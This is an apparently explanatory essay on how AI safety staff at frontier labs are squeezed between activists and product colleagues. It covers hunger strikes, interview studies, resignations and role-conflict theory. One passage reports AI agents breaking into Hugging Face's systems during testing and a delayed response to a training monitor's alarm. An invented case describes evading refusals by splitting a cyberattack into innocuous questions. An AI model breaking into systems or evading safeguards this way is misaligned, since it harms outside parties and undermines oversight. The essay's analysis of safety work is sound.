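He addressed his demands to the company and its chief executive, but his public statement also called on employees to stop their "reckless actions". In a video call with another hunger striker, he questioned the integrity of everyone who worked there. He retold the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people, then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." He ended the fast after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026).

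A supporter of the hunger strike argued on a forum that Anthropic was a sensible choice because so many of its employees care about safety, so a striker at the entrance would start more debate there than at a company whose staff were less worried. If that is right, the tactic puts the most pressure on employees who already take the danger seriously and little on colleagues who think it is imaginary.

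Trazzi started his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. After about a week, Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. He had asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race, but he may have held that view before the fasts began.

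During the strike, Trazzi wrote that Google and Google DeepMind employees were among those who had supported him in the street. A critic of the strike doubted that this meant much, because some people at Google DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI and could sympathise with a protester without changing what they did at work. The critic also argued that a hunger strike is designed to make whoever refuses the demand look like a villain. Trazzi denied portraying Hassabis as one.

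Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the public offering. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes an update that Callender posted on the third day, but it was published on 27 November, which Davis counted as the fifth. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

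Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet two of them by itself. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or halt all AI development and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Other conditions depend on governments, on his health or on whether he finds a better use for his time. None of the eight requires employees to resign or speak out. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several others sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

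Callender says he spoke to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), which was repeating other outlets' reports. Even if he and Trazzi described their conversations accurately, the employees who stop to talk to a hunger striker are probably the ones who like him best, since anyone who felt angry or upset could have used another door.

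A junior safety researcher may walk past a hunger striker every morning but cannot call a meeting with Amodei, put a warning on a product or sign a treaty. The executives who could meet the protesters' demands may be travelling or working from home.

### Threats and the lockdown at OpenAI

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to WIRED, police had received a call that morning about a man allegedly making threats near the offices. According to an internal message, the man was linked to Stop AI and had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company circulated three pictures of him. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat, but that the company was still taking precautions. It told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and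 to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

Those instructions applied to safety staff too. A person who had spent years warning about AI had to hide their employer's name because someone with the same fear might attack. Stop AI ended its public statement on the incident with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." In a complaint about the group, one forum user wrote that hundreds of people were understandably anxious that day.

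The rest of Stop AI's statement condemned the man's conduct. The group said he was a member who had assaulted another member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had made remarks renouncing nonviolence. It had expelled him, told the police that it feared for AI developers, and warned security teams at the major companies, but said it knew of no specific threat. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still missing in April 2026.

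PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and stressed that it was separate from Stop AI. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent. Organisers check signs before a protest and reject any that could suggest violence, including pictures of blood. A volunteer makes sure the crowd keeps the pavement clear. According to PauseAI US, Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors.

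Police have arrested Stop AI supporters for blocking doors, which is illegal but very different from threatening to hurt someone. In February 2025 they arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's office. Reichstadter went to jail that December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. By April 2026 Stop AI was saying it had removed him from the group in 2025 as well.

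In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both protest groups faced questions about their part in the movement. In another incident after the lockdown, police detained a person who had made threatening statements about OpenAI's building. The security team asked employees not to let anyone follow them through the doors and told them to expect more police around the office. Precautions like these can make an ordinary protest more frightening, because an employee who sees a crowd outside can't quickly tell which group organised it.

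### Whether activists consider the staff

Some activists consider the staff of the companies they target. A forum post argued that people who seek modest changes at AI companies understand them better than radicals do, because they need to know how office politics affects safety work at each company. According to the post, radicals often treat the companies as "faceless bogeymen". A PauseAI volunteer who had given up a career in machine learning replied that this did not match their experience. The organisers of a recent campaign, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific promises about testing its models, had considered how the company's staff would feel.

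Safety staff can agree with a complaint about a broken promise. Those who had wanted the company to keep the promise might even find the campaign useful. The volunteer's account covers one campaign, though, and doesn't include what the staff thought of it.

The volunteer conceded part of the post's criticism, saying that some activists were angrier and that real two-way conversation with people at the labs had been a struggle. The volunteer also gave the angrier activists' best argument, which was that lab employees may accept a certain risk for themselves, but they impose it on everyone else without asking.

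### Whether confrontation helps moderate allies

Social scientists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a radical flank can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue, or harm them by tarnishing the whole movement, especially if it turns violent. Her example of the first effect was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won real policy changes.

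The example is encouraging for protesters, but it is hard to know how much of the change the protests caused. Energy prices in Britain were rising steeply around the same time, which gave people another reason to care about insulation. Home insulation was also a familiar idea with obvious benefits, whereas a halt to frontier AI would cost the companies a great deal.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, expects a popular movement to damage moderates. He has warned that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". The PauseAI volunteer took the opposite view, that radicals make people more willing to listen to moderates.

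Either effect could occur inside a lab. When people outside are demanding a permanent ban, a safety researcher who asks for one more week of testing may look reasonable. After a lockdown, a product manager may instead associate the researcher's warnings with the man whose picture the security team sent round. Most of the debate about radical flanks concerns voters and governments. The coworkers of safety staff could react quite differently because the protests are aimed at them.

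## How product-focused colleagues come to see safety staff as obstacles

A product manager can respect safety work and still resent a safety review. In interview studies of responsible-AI practitioners, most coworkers are friendly about the work until it threatens a launch date. Those studies cover technology companies in general. Evidence from frontier labs is thinner, mainly resignation statements and news reports.

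Three of the interview studies are especially useful here. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers from 12 companies, in fields ranging from computer vision to hardware security.

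The samples are small, and all three teams found some interviewees through personal contacts or referrals. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But many of those who turned Ali and colleagues down cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the worst experiences may be missing. The interviews are good evidence of how friction arises, but they can't show how common it is.

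### Launches bring the rewards

At the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, leaders set launch dates and judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users. An ethics worker identified as Sam in the study found product teams open to her suggestions, but they would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." She said nobody was antagonistic. The teams were under pressure to release the product, and nobody was going to promote them for delaying a launch to be careful.

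The reviewers' own incentives were often no better. The practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed most commonly said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Volunteers had trouble fitting their responsible-AI work into performance reviews. Some practitioners tried to argue in commercial terms, pointing out that a fault is cheaper to fix before a launch than after it.

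That argument is hard to prove in any particular case. One intern in the study by Ali and colleagues worked at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show this while he was there.

Product teams come to see safety staff as obstacles partly because they see the delays but not the failures those delays prevent. Suppose a reviewer delays ten launches by a week each, and one of the delays prevents a serious failure. All ten teams will remember missing their dates, and even the team whose product would have failed may conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

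### The review comes late

Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. Everyone then had to rush to fix whatever the review found, if they could fix it at all. Gabriel, an interviewee, wondered why teams came to the review so late. He thought earlier contact would prevent most of the anger, because a team minds a major change much less before it has done the work.

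One likely reason managers put off early reviews is that a reviewer may ask for new data or a round of relabelling. Ethics staff sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for this work out of their own project budgets.

A reviewer who is brought in late has fewer options to recommend. Early in a project, a reviewer can suggest a different dataset or a narrower feature. In the last week, the reviewer may have to either approve the product or ask the team to miss its launch date. Even a flexible reviewer can then look like an obstacle to a team that would have found them easy to work with a few months earlier.

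Researchers can also be too slow for the product teams. One person Deng and colleagues interviewed had worked on models that describe images for blind users. By the time the research group published a paper on the models' limitations, the product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. In another case, a research team was uncomfortable releasing a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as binary, but felt pressure from a product manager to release it quickly.

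### The reviewer brings bad news but cannot decide

Most of the ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues had no power to demand changes. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back a team that got in the way of somebody's launch. Without that backing, the staff relied on tact. An interviewee called Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, found out who on a team had the most influence before he presented his results. Another interviewee needed engineers' help but worried about messaging them too often.

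These methods sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on the people involved. Some product staff became defensive. Others acknowledged the criticism but said they would not act on it, or tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff, who knew less about the model. At one company in the study by Deng and colleagues, developers built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers and disregarded the research group's guidelines. They could do so without consequences because they reported to a manager outside research.

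Dave eventually left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and tell the team to stop, and that nothing would protect him afterwards. He pointed out that people in this position are often too junior to make that decision. Many interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who often felt the strongest duty to speak up and had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile.

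### Reorganisations and reputations

A reviewer who depends on goodwill needs time to build it. Technology companies reorganise often, and the intern at the attention-driven company had three bosses in three months. According to Ali and colleagues, reorganisations could break up relationships that ethics staff still needed. Rakova and colleagues found that whether people could resolve a dispute often depended on their network of trusted coworkers.

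After a reorganisation, the new product manager has not seen the safety reviewer quietly help teams launch on time, and their first real conversation may be about a delay. A reorganisation can also help the reviewer by moving colleagues who were still annoyed about an earlier delay.

The evidence is weakest on whether product teams then remember the reviewer as the person who causes delays. Reviewers do fear this. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software told Deng and colleagues that they worried people, especially those under 18, might misuse it. The researcher did not raise the concern because the manager was excited about the project and they did not want to be a "buzz killer". Another participant said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged people from telling managers about possible harms. But nobody had called the junior researcher a buzz killer, and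 the researcher was only guessing what the manager would think.

Researchers have rarely asked product staff for their views. Ali and colleagues interviewed four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spoke to a director at a large company, whom they call Siva, about how such staff might see the ethics teams. Siva bristled at the idea of consulting the fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but managers can't resent a team they don't know exists, so at very large companies these teams may be ignored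 more often than they are disliked.

### How far this applies to frontier labs

The interviews with responsible-AI practitioners are several years old, and the work has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, that the work had become more routine, and that companies used more toolkits and guidelines. Practitioners still often lacked training and support from their organisations. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence is mostly people's descriptions of their own jobs.

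Safety staff at frontier labs have some advantages over the people in these studies. Safety is their official job, and their coworkers almost certainly know about them because a safety report comes out with each major model. Some also have written thresholds. Engineers in the study by Ali and colleagues would ask a fairness specialist whether a model needed to score 80 or 85 per cent, and there was often no clear answer. OpenAI's framework at least lists the abilities that require more safeguards, although deciding whether GPT-6 Astra had those abilities still took expert judgement. A tester can tell an angry colleague that the rule caused the delay, but the rule also makes the test result matter more, so the colleague has more reason to dispute it.

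Safety staff can also find it harder to convince people. One participant in the study by Rakova and colleagues circulated screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to win support. A researcher who fears that a future model will escape human control has no such example to show. The best available evidence may be a strange result from an artificial test, which a sceptical engineer can attribute to the test's design.

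The findings about launch-date pressure and friction over late reviews probably apply well to frontier labs, because they also release products on tight schedules. The findings about powerlessness apply less well to labs that require a safety assessment before release. The interview studies can't show whether product staff at these labs dislike their safety colleagues.

### What departing staff have said

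Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Lawfare reported that he also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power. Safety researchers and product teams need the same chips, so an experiment can annoy a product colleague even if it never delays a launch.

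Leike blamed the leadership and did not describe coworkers as hostile. A 2025 Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, also pointed to the leadership. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the article alleged that Sam Altman had seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time shortly before the board fired him in 2023. If that is right, product managers who hurried a review were following their chief executive's example.

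Other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months after Leike did. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said resignations had decimated the staff working on the dangers of highly capable future AI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, left in October. The number of departures does little to explain why each person left, but those who remained had fewer experienced allies in the next argument about a launch.

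Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, when he posted a two-page resignation letter on X. According to *The Safety Exodus*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He had seen this in himself, in society in general and in the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The letter may be evidence of commercial pressure on safety work, as readers have taken it to be, but Sharma does not say in this passage who applied the pressure or what they wanted him to set aside.

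10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported Sharma's departure alongside that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week. She objected to a specific product decision, advertising in ChatGPT. Her objection is easier to assess than Sharma's letter, although it has less to do with catastrophic risk.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and not taking enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻,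 adds that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

Robinson described his coworkers as people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His account fits the interview studies well, since friendly and capable people can still leave too little time for safety if the company keeps giving them new launches.

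An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, adding, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The tests of Astra partly support this reply, because they changed what OpenAI had to do before release. Robinson could still be right that the usual pace is too fast. Records of how many days testers had for each of the 12 launches, and how often they asked for more time, would help outsiders judge who is closer to the truth.

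### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people and said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). The company did not say what the information was or who received it, and early coverage included no statement from the researchers.

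Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, left in July. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information. Many safety staff would condemn the harm to the company if a researcher gave away the details of a training method. They might view sharing a worrying test result with outside experts quite differently.

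The case matters for relations between coworkers even if the facts never come out. Many safety staff have friends and former colleagues at outside safety organisations, and a product engineer who reads about an alleged leak may start to see those friendships as a security risk. The engineer may then invite fewer safety people to early discussions, which would delay their reviews further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), the firings and Robinson's resignation came close together, but TechCrunch did not report any connection between them.

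### The case for launching quickly

Product staff have good arguments against delaying a release. A delay keeps a useful model from the people it would help, and it costs the company revenue, some of which funds safety research. If competitors do not wait, customers may switch to a model that had less testing. A safety researcher who asks for another week should be able to say what they are likely to learn in that time.

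Warnings can also be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was very weak by later standards. Engineers who remember the episode have some reason to ask for more than a plausible story about harm, though the staged release also gave OpenAI time to look for misuse. And if nine out of ten delays prevent nothing, nine teams are right that their own delay was unnecessary, even if the tenth delay justifies the policy.

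Siva's complaint that a small team could not keep auditing all of a large company's products also deserves an answer. He said that each product team had its own standards and reviews. Product staff often know a system's weaknesses better than a visiting reviewer. They may also feel that researchers blame them unfairly. Many of the researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed thought product teams should be mainly responsible for assessing the harm that research might do. A product manager has a fair grievance if a research department provides a new method without warning of its risks and then calls the launch careless.

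The most important argument is that releasing a model reveals faults that testing misses. Millions of users will try things that no internal team would think of, and the company can then fix the faults they find. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Robinson accepted that the company had thrived on it, but he argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Both sides agree that companies learn from mistakes, but they disagree about whether the next mistake will be small enough to recover from. The answer may depend on the danger, because fixing a model after release is a reasonable way to deal with rude answers but not with help in making a biological weapon.

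One of Robinson's own examples complicates the argument about launch dates. In an incident he cited, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing, so a later public launch would not have prevented it. According to 华尔街见闻, he also described a later case in which a monitoring system raised an alarm during training, but it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand. Better controls inside the lab would address such failures more directly than a delayed release, and product managers might find those controls easier to accept.

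### Labs where safety is part of the identity

Open contempt for safety work should be less likely at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. A product manager who mocked safety work there would be ridiculing the company's reason for existing. Safety researchers can also appeal to the company's stated purpose, and many of their colleagues can read the full risk report.

A shared concern for safety may make some disagreements harder. Coworkers who joined because they care about safety already think of themselves as careful, so a request for more caution can sound like an accusation. They can also defend a launch on safety grounds, since Anthropic argues that keeping up with its competitors serves safety. A researcher who wants a delay then has to argue with someone who claims the same goal. One participant in the study by Deng and colleagues felt peer pressure to show that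 their research fitted the company's mission. That pressure could be stronger at a company whose mission is to make AI safe.

Sharma's letter suggests that this kind of identity doesn't remove the pressure. Jacob Coxon later left publicly too, in September. But two departures, one of them explained in very general terms, are not enough to rank Anthropic against OpenAI.

OpenAI gives some people with strong safety views real authority. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment work and helped develop training from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, according to 华尔街见闻. On joining, he warned of a serious risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. An ordinary tester may have little to do with the committee, but a product manager can less easily dismiss a worry as eccentric when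 a board member has expressed it publicly.

Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company with many products besides AI models. Its safety staff may have more in common with the people in the interview studies, who often had to influence distant teams that had their own managers and goals. Most public accounts of friction come from OpenAI, either because it has more friction or because its former employees have been more willing to describe it.

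### Hostility from accelerationists

Outside the labs, some people oppose safety work on principle. Accelerationists believe that developing technology as fast as possible is good for humanity, and many of them see calls for caution as a greater danger than AI itself. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto saying that slowing AI down would cost lives. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he described as a long campaign against technology. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but online, accelerationists call people who worry about AI "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

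An engineer who thinks of a colleague as a doomer can discount that colleague's next warning without looking at the test results behind it. If investors and hiring managers think the same way, time on a safety team could also count against someone who later wants to join or start another company. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens.

People who resign over safety also attract hostility for their supposed motives. After Robinson's essay appeared, 凤凰网 reported that one person on X wanted anyone who publicly leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to have to disclose how many shares they held and how much they had cashed out. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to say what he liked about it. These commenters may not be accelerationists, since a campaigner who wants to close the labs could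 make the same joke. Others praised the essay for treating safety as a practical subject with an existing body of knowledge.

The proposal to disclose shares has some merit, because readers might want to know when someone has already sold millions of dollars' worth and is rich enough to risk offending a former employer. However, a rule that covered only people who leave in protest would miss the employees who defend fast launches while they still own shares. The size of Robinson's fortune also would not show whether someone at OpenAI should have stopped the training run sooner.

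## What both pressures together do to professional identity

Outside critics have an obvious reason to suspect a safety researcher who owns shares in a lab, because a delayed launch could cost the researcher money. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic pointed out that the same shares can be useful inside the company. An employee who argues for a delay can tell coworkers that it is right even though it will hurt everyone's finances, including the employee's own. Giving up the shares would reassure people outside the company, but it would also weaken this argument with coworkers.

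Activists and product colleagues often want different things from a safety researcher, so an act that earns one group's trust can lose the other's. This matters for professional identity, which depends partly on the groups people feel they belong to and on whether those groups accept them. The theory comes from research on other jobs, and public statements by a few employees provide a rough check on whether it applies to AI safety staff.

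### An illustration: a fault found a week before launch

In an invented case, a researcher is testing a model a week before its release. She finds that it refuses to help with a cyberattack when a user asks outright, but gives useful help if the user splits the attack into a dozen innocent-looking questions. An engineer can add a filter in two days, and in her tests it stops about two-thirds of the attempts. A thorough fix would take another month of training. Like most safety staff, she can advise on the release but not decide it.

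She could try to block the launch by recommending against it in writing and taking the matter to the executives. Colleagues who have worked towards the date for months may ask why she didn't find the fault sooner. They could also reasonably ask whether the model gives attackers anything they can't already get from a competitor's product. If she wins, the model comes out a month late, and her colleagues know how the delay affected them. Her critics outside the lab will probably never learn that she argued for the delay, and anyone who thinks the lab should not release such models just sees another release.

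If she accepts the filter, the product team may decide she is easy to work with and bring her in earlier next time. She would also keep the benefits that *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists for people inside a lab, such as direct access to the newest models and a close view of how the company decides to release them. Even a partial fix is more than many reviewers get. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out.

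An outside critic who reads about the filter in the safety report may conclude that she helped to release a model she knew was unsafe. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that the labs' safety frameworks "imply unreasonable confidence". A reader who agrees could see the filter as a good example of that confidence.

She could also let the launch go ahead and publish a paper about the fault once the thorough fix is ready. Her colleagues may not mind if managers have cleared the paper, and researchers at other labs could check their own models for the same weakness. Critics would probably be divided. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research and expresses a wish for more. Other critics would object that the public had spent a month exposed to a danger the company knew about.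 *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* mocks the way labs show off such work: "look, pretty visualisations of what’s going on inside AI". Critics could mock a careful paper on a fault the company has already fixed in the same way.

If she resigned, people like Elmore, who urges lab employees to quit, would approve, especially if she gave her reasons publicly. Her teammates would have a week to deal with the fault, with one fewer person who understood it. Some might feel abandoned, and others might take her public reasons as an accusation against them. Resigning quietly would spare their feelings, but outsiders couldn't tell whether she had left in protest or for a better-paid job.

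The timing makes the conflict much worse. If she had found the fault three months earlier, the team could have fixed it properly without missing the launch date, and only people who opposed any release would have objected. Each group would also be divided. Some product engineers would want to stop the launch, and some activists would rather she stayed to look for the next fault.

### Role conflict and the intention to quit

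Robert Kahn and colleagues set out the classic theory of role conflict in *Organizational Stress* (1964). In their account, one manager can create role conflict by asking for both speed and thoroughness when there is only time for one. It can also come from conflicting demands from two people at work, from competing roles in different parts of a person's life, or from a clash between the job and the person's own values.

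The researcher in the example could face several of these at once. The product manager and the head of safety may make incompatible requests of her. She also has a separate role as a member of the AI safety community, whose other members may expect things of her that nobody at the company has asked for. Kahn and colleagues found more conflict in jobs that require regular dealings with people outside the organisation. Safety staff who write public reports or work with outside testers have such jobs.

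*A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) combined the results of 96 articles on role conflict and role ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what a job requires. Across 23 samples totaling about 4,000 workers, role conflict correlated at 0.28 with tension and anxiety, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It correlated at 0.21 with the intention to leave, based on 13 samples and about 1,900 workers. When Jackson and Schuler corrected for imprecise measurement and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores, the correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.34.

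These links are moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57 of every 100 people in the higher half for role conflict are also in the higher half for wanting to leave, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. With the corrected correlation, the number is about 61. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the role conflict or the wish to leave came first. Someone who already wants to leave may find ordinary demands less reasonable.

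Role conflict had almost no relation to absence or to objective measures of performance, although only three samples covered each. Other people's ratings of workers' performance were only slightly lower when role conflict was high. A researcher under pressure from both activists and colleagues might therefore keep coming to work and testing models well, and a manager who looked only at the results might not notice a problem until the researcher resigned.

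Newer research supports this. A 2026 meta-analysis of 515 studies from six decades, led by Gargi Sawhney of Auburn University, compared three common sources of stress at work: role conflict, role ambiguity and having too much to do. Role conflict was the strongest driver of the intention to quit, according to HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*. People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* adds that role conflict was also the leading driver of burnout and psychological distress.

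Role ambiguity did more damage to most of the other outcomes, including engagement and performance. Safety staff may face it too. If nobody has told the researcher how serious a fault must be before she should hold up a launch, she has to guess, and either group can later tell her that she guessed wrong. A written threshold can make clear what the company expects of her, but activists have not agreed to it.

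All these figures need care when applied to pressure from activists, because the research is strong evidence about contradictory demands at work but much weaker evidence about demands from a political or moral community. Jackson and Schuler estimated that about 85 per cent of the research used the same questionnaire. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a guide from a US centre for the child welfare workforce, quotes one of the questionnaire's eight statements on role conflict: "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". A safety researcher whose manager and product colleagues agree might score low on this, even if half her friends think she should resign. Sawhney's example of role conflict is a supervisor who asks for a job to be done one way and, the next day, slightly differently.

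### How people defend a job that others condemn

Role conflict explains why the researcher may want to leave, but many people stay in jobs that others look down on and remain proud of them. In *How can you do it?* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner tried to explain why, drawing on earlier research into "dirty work", a sociological term for jobs that other people see as tainted. That research mostly found that these workers think well of their occupation. Ashforth and Kreiner argued that stigma encourages people in the same job to form a strong group culture, which gives them shared ways to defend their work.

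Workers can reframe the job by giving it a better meaning, as when a funeral director describes it as helping families grieve. They can recalibrate, changing the standard for what counts as bad or as success. They can also refocus on parts of the job that nobody objects to, such as the skill it takes. They compare themselves with people who make them look good, and give more weight to outsiders who approve of them than to those who don't.

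Safety staff could defend their work in several ways. A researcher might describe the job as protecting the public from inside the company, or count each fault found as a success even though the lab is still building more powerful models. She might prefer to talk about the science. She might compare her lab with a less careful competitor and give little weight to critics who have never tested a frontier model. She could be right, since her lab may really be more careful than its competitor and some critics may know very little about testing.

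A defence that works with one group can offend the other. An activist who hears a safety researcher offer to help make a better product, as some ethics workers do, could take the offer as proof that safety staff work for the product. If the researcher tells activists that she is there to stop a reckless company from doing something terrible, her product colleagues will reasonably ask whether she thinks they are reckless.

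The researcher faces a similar problem if she draws closer to coworkers, because she has to choose which ones. If she grows closer to the whole company, activists' criticism may hurt less, but she may find it harder to oppose a launch. If she spends most of her time with the safety team, she has allies against both activists and product colleagues, though product colleagues may come to see the team as a clique.

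The theory also fits some facts badly. Jobs at frontier labs are highly paid and many people want them, which is unusual for stigmatised work. Most product teams in the interviews by Ali and colleagues were friendly to the ethics staff. Safety staff also often respect the activists' judgement and share their fears. A funeral director can dismiss a squeamish stranger as ignorant more easily than a safety researcher can dismiss someone who taught her why AI might be dangerous.

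*Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*, a later paper by Kreiner and Ashforth, extends the theory to jobs with milder stigma. It covers workers who identify with their occupation, workers who reject it, and workers who do both because they face conflicting pressures from their occupation and society. Safety staff seem closest to the last group, as they can be proud of their tests while disliking what the company does with the model afterwards.

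### Loyalty to both the employer and the cause

In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) call people in this position "tempered radicals". They are committed both to the organisation they work for and to a cause or community that may be at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience, so the paper carefully describes such people but does not measure how many there are.

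Tempered radicals often work through small changes that colleagues can accept, such as the filter in the launch example, and they keep in touch with people outside who share their cause. Each compromise may be sensible, but people on both sides can suspect a tempered radical of hypocrisy. Colleagues may doubt her loyalty to the company, and fellow campaigners may wonder whether she still believes in the cause.

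Environmental specialists at large companies are a close comparison for AI safety staff. For *“Hippies on the third floor”* (2012), Christopher Wright, Daniel Nyberg and David Grant interviewed about three dozen sustainability managers and consultants in Australia. Companies employed them to reduce environmental harm while the rest of the business went on causing some of it. Wright and colleagues found that the specialists moved between several identities, depending on whom they were dealing with.

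As a "green change agent", a specialist encouraged colleagues to care about the environment and change how the company worked. With executives or clients, the same person could become a "rational manager", who presented the environment as a matter of costs, risks and profits. Specialists were "committed activists" mainly away from the office or among sympathetic people, and in this role they could openly criticize business and politics. The stories they told about their careers, such as a sudden awakening to climate change, helped connect these identities.

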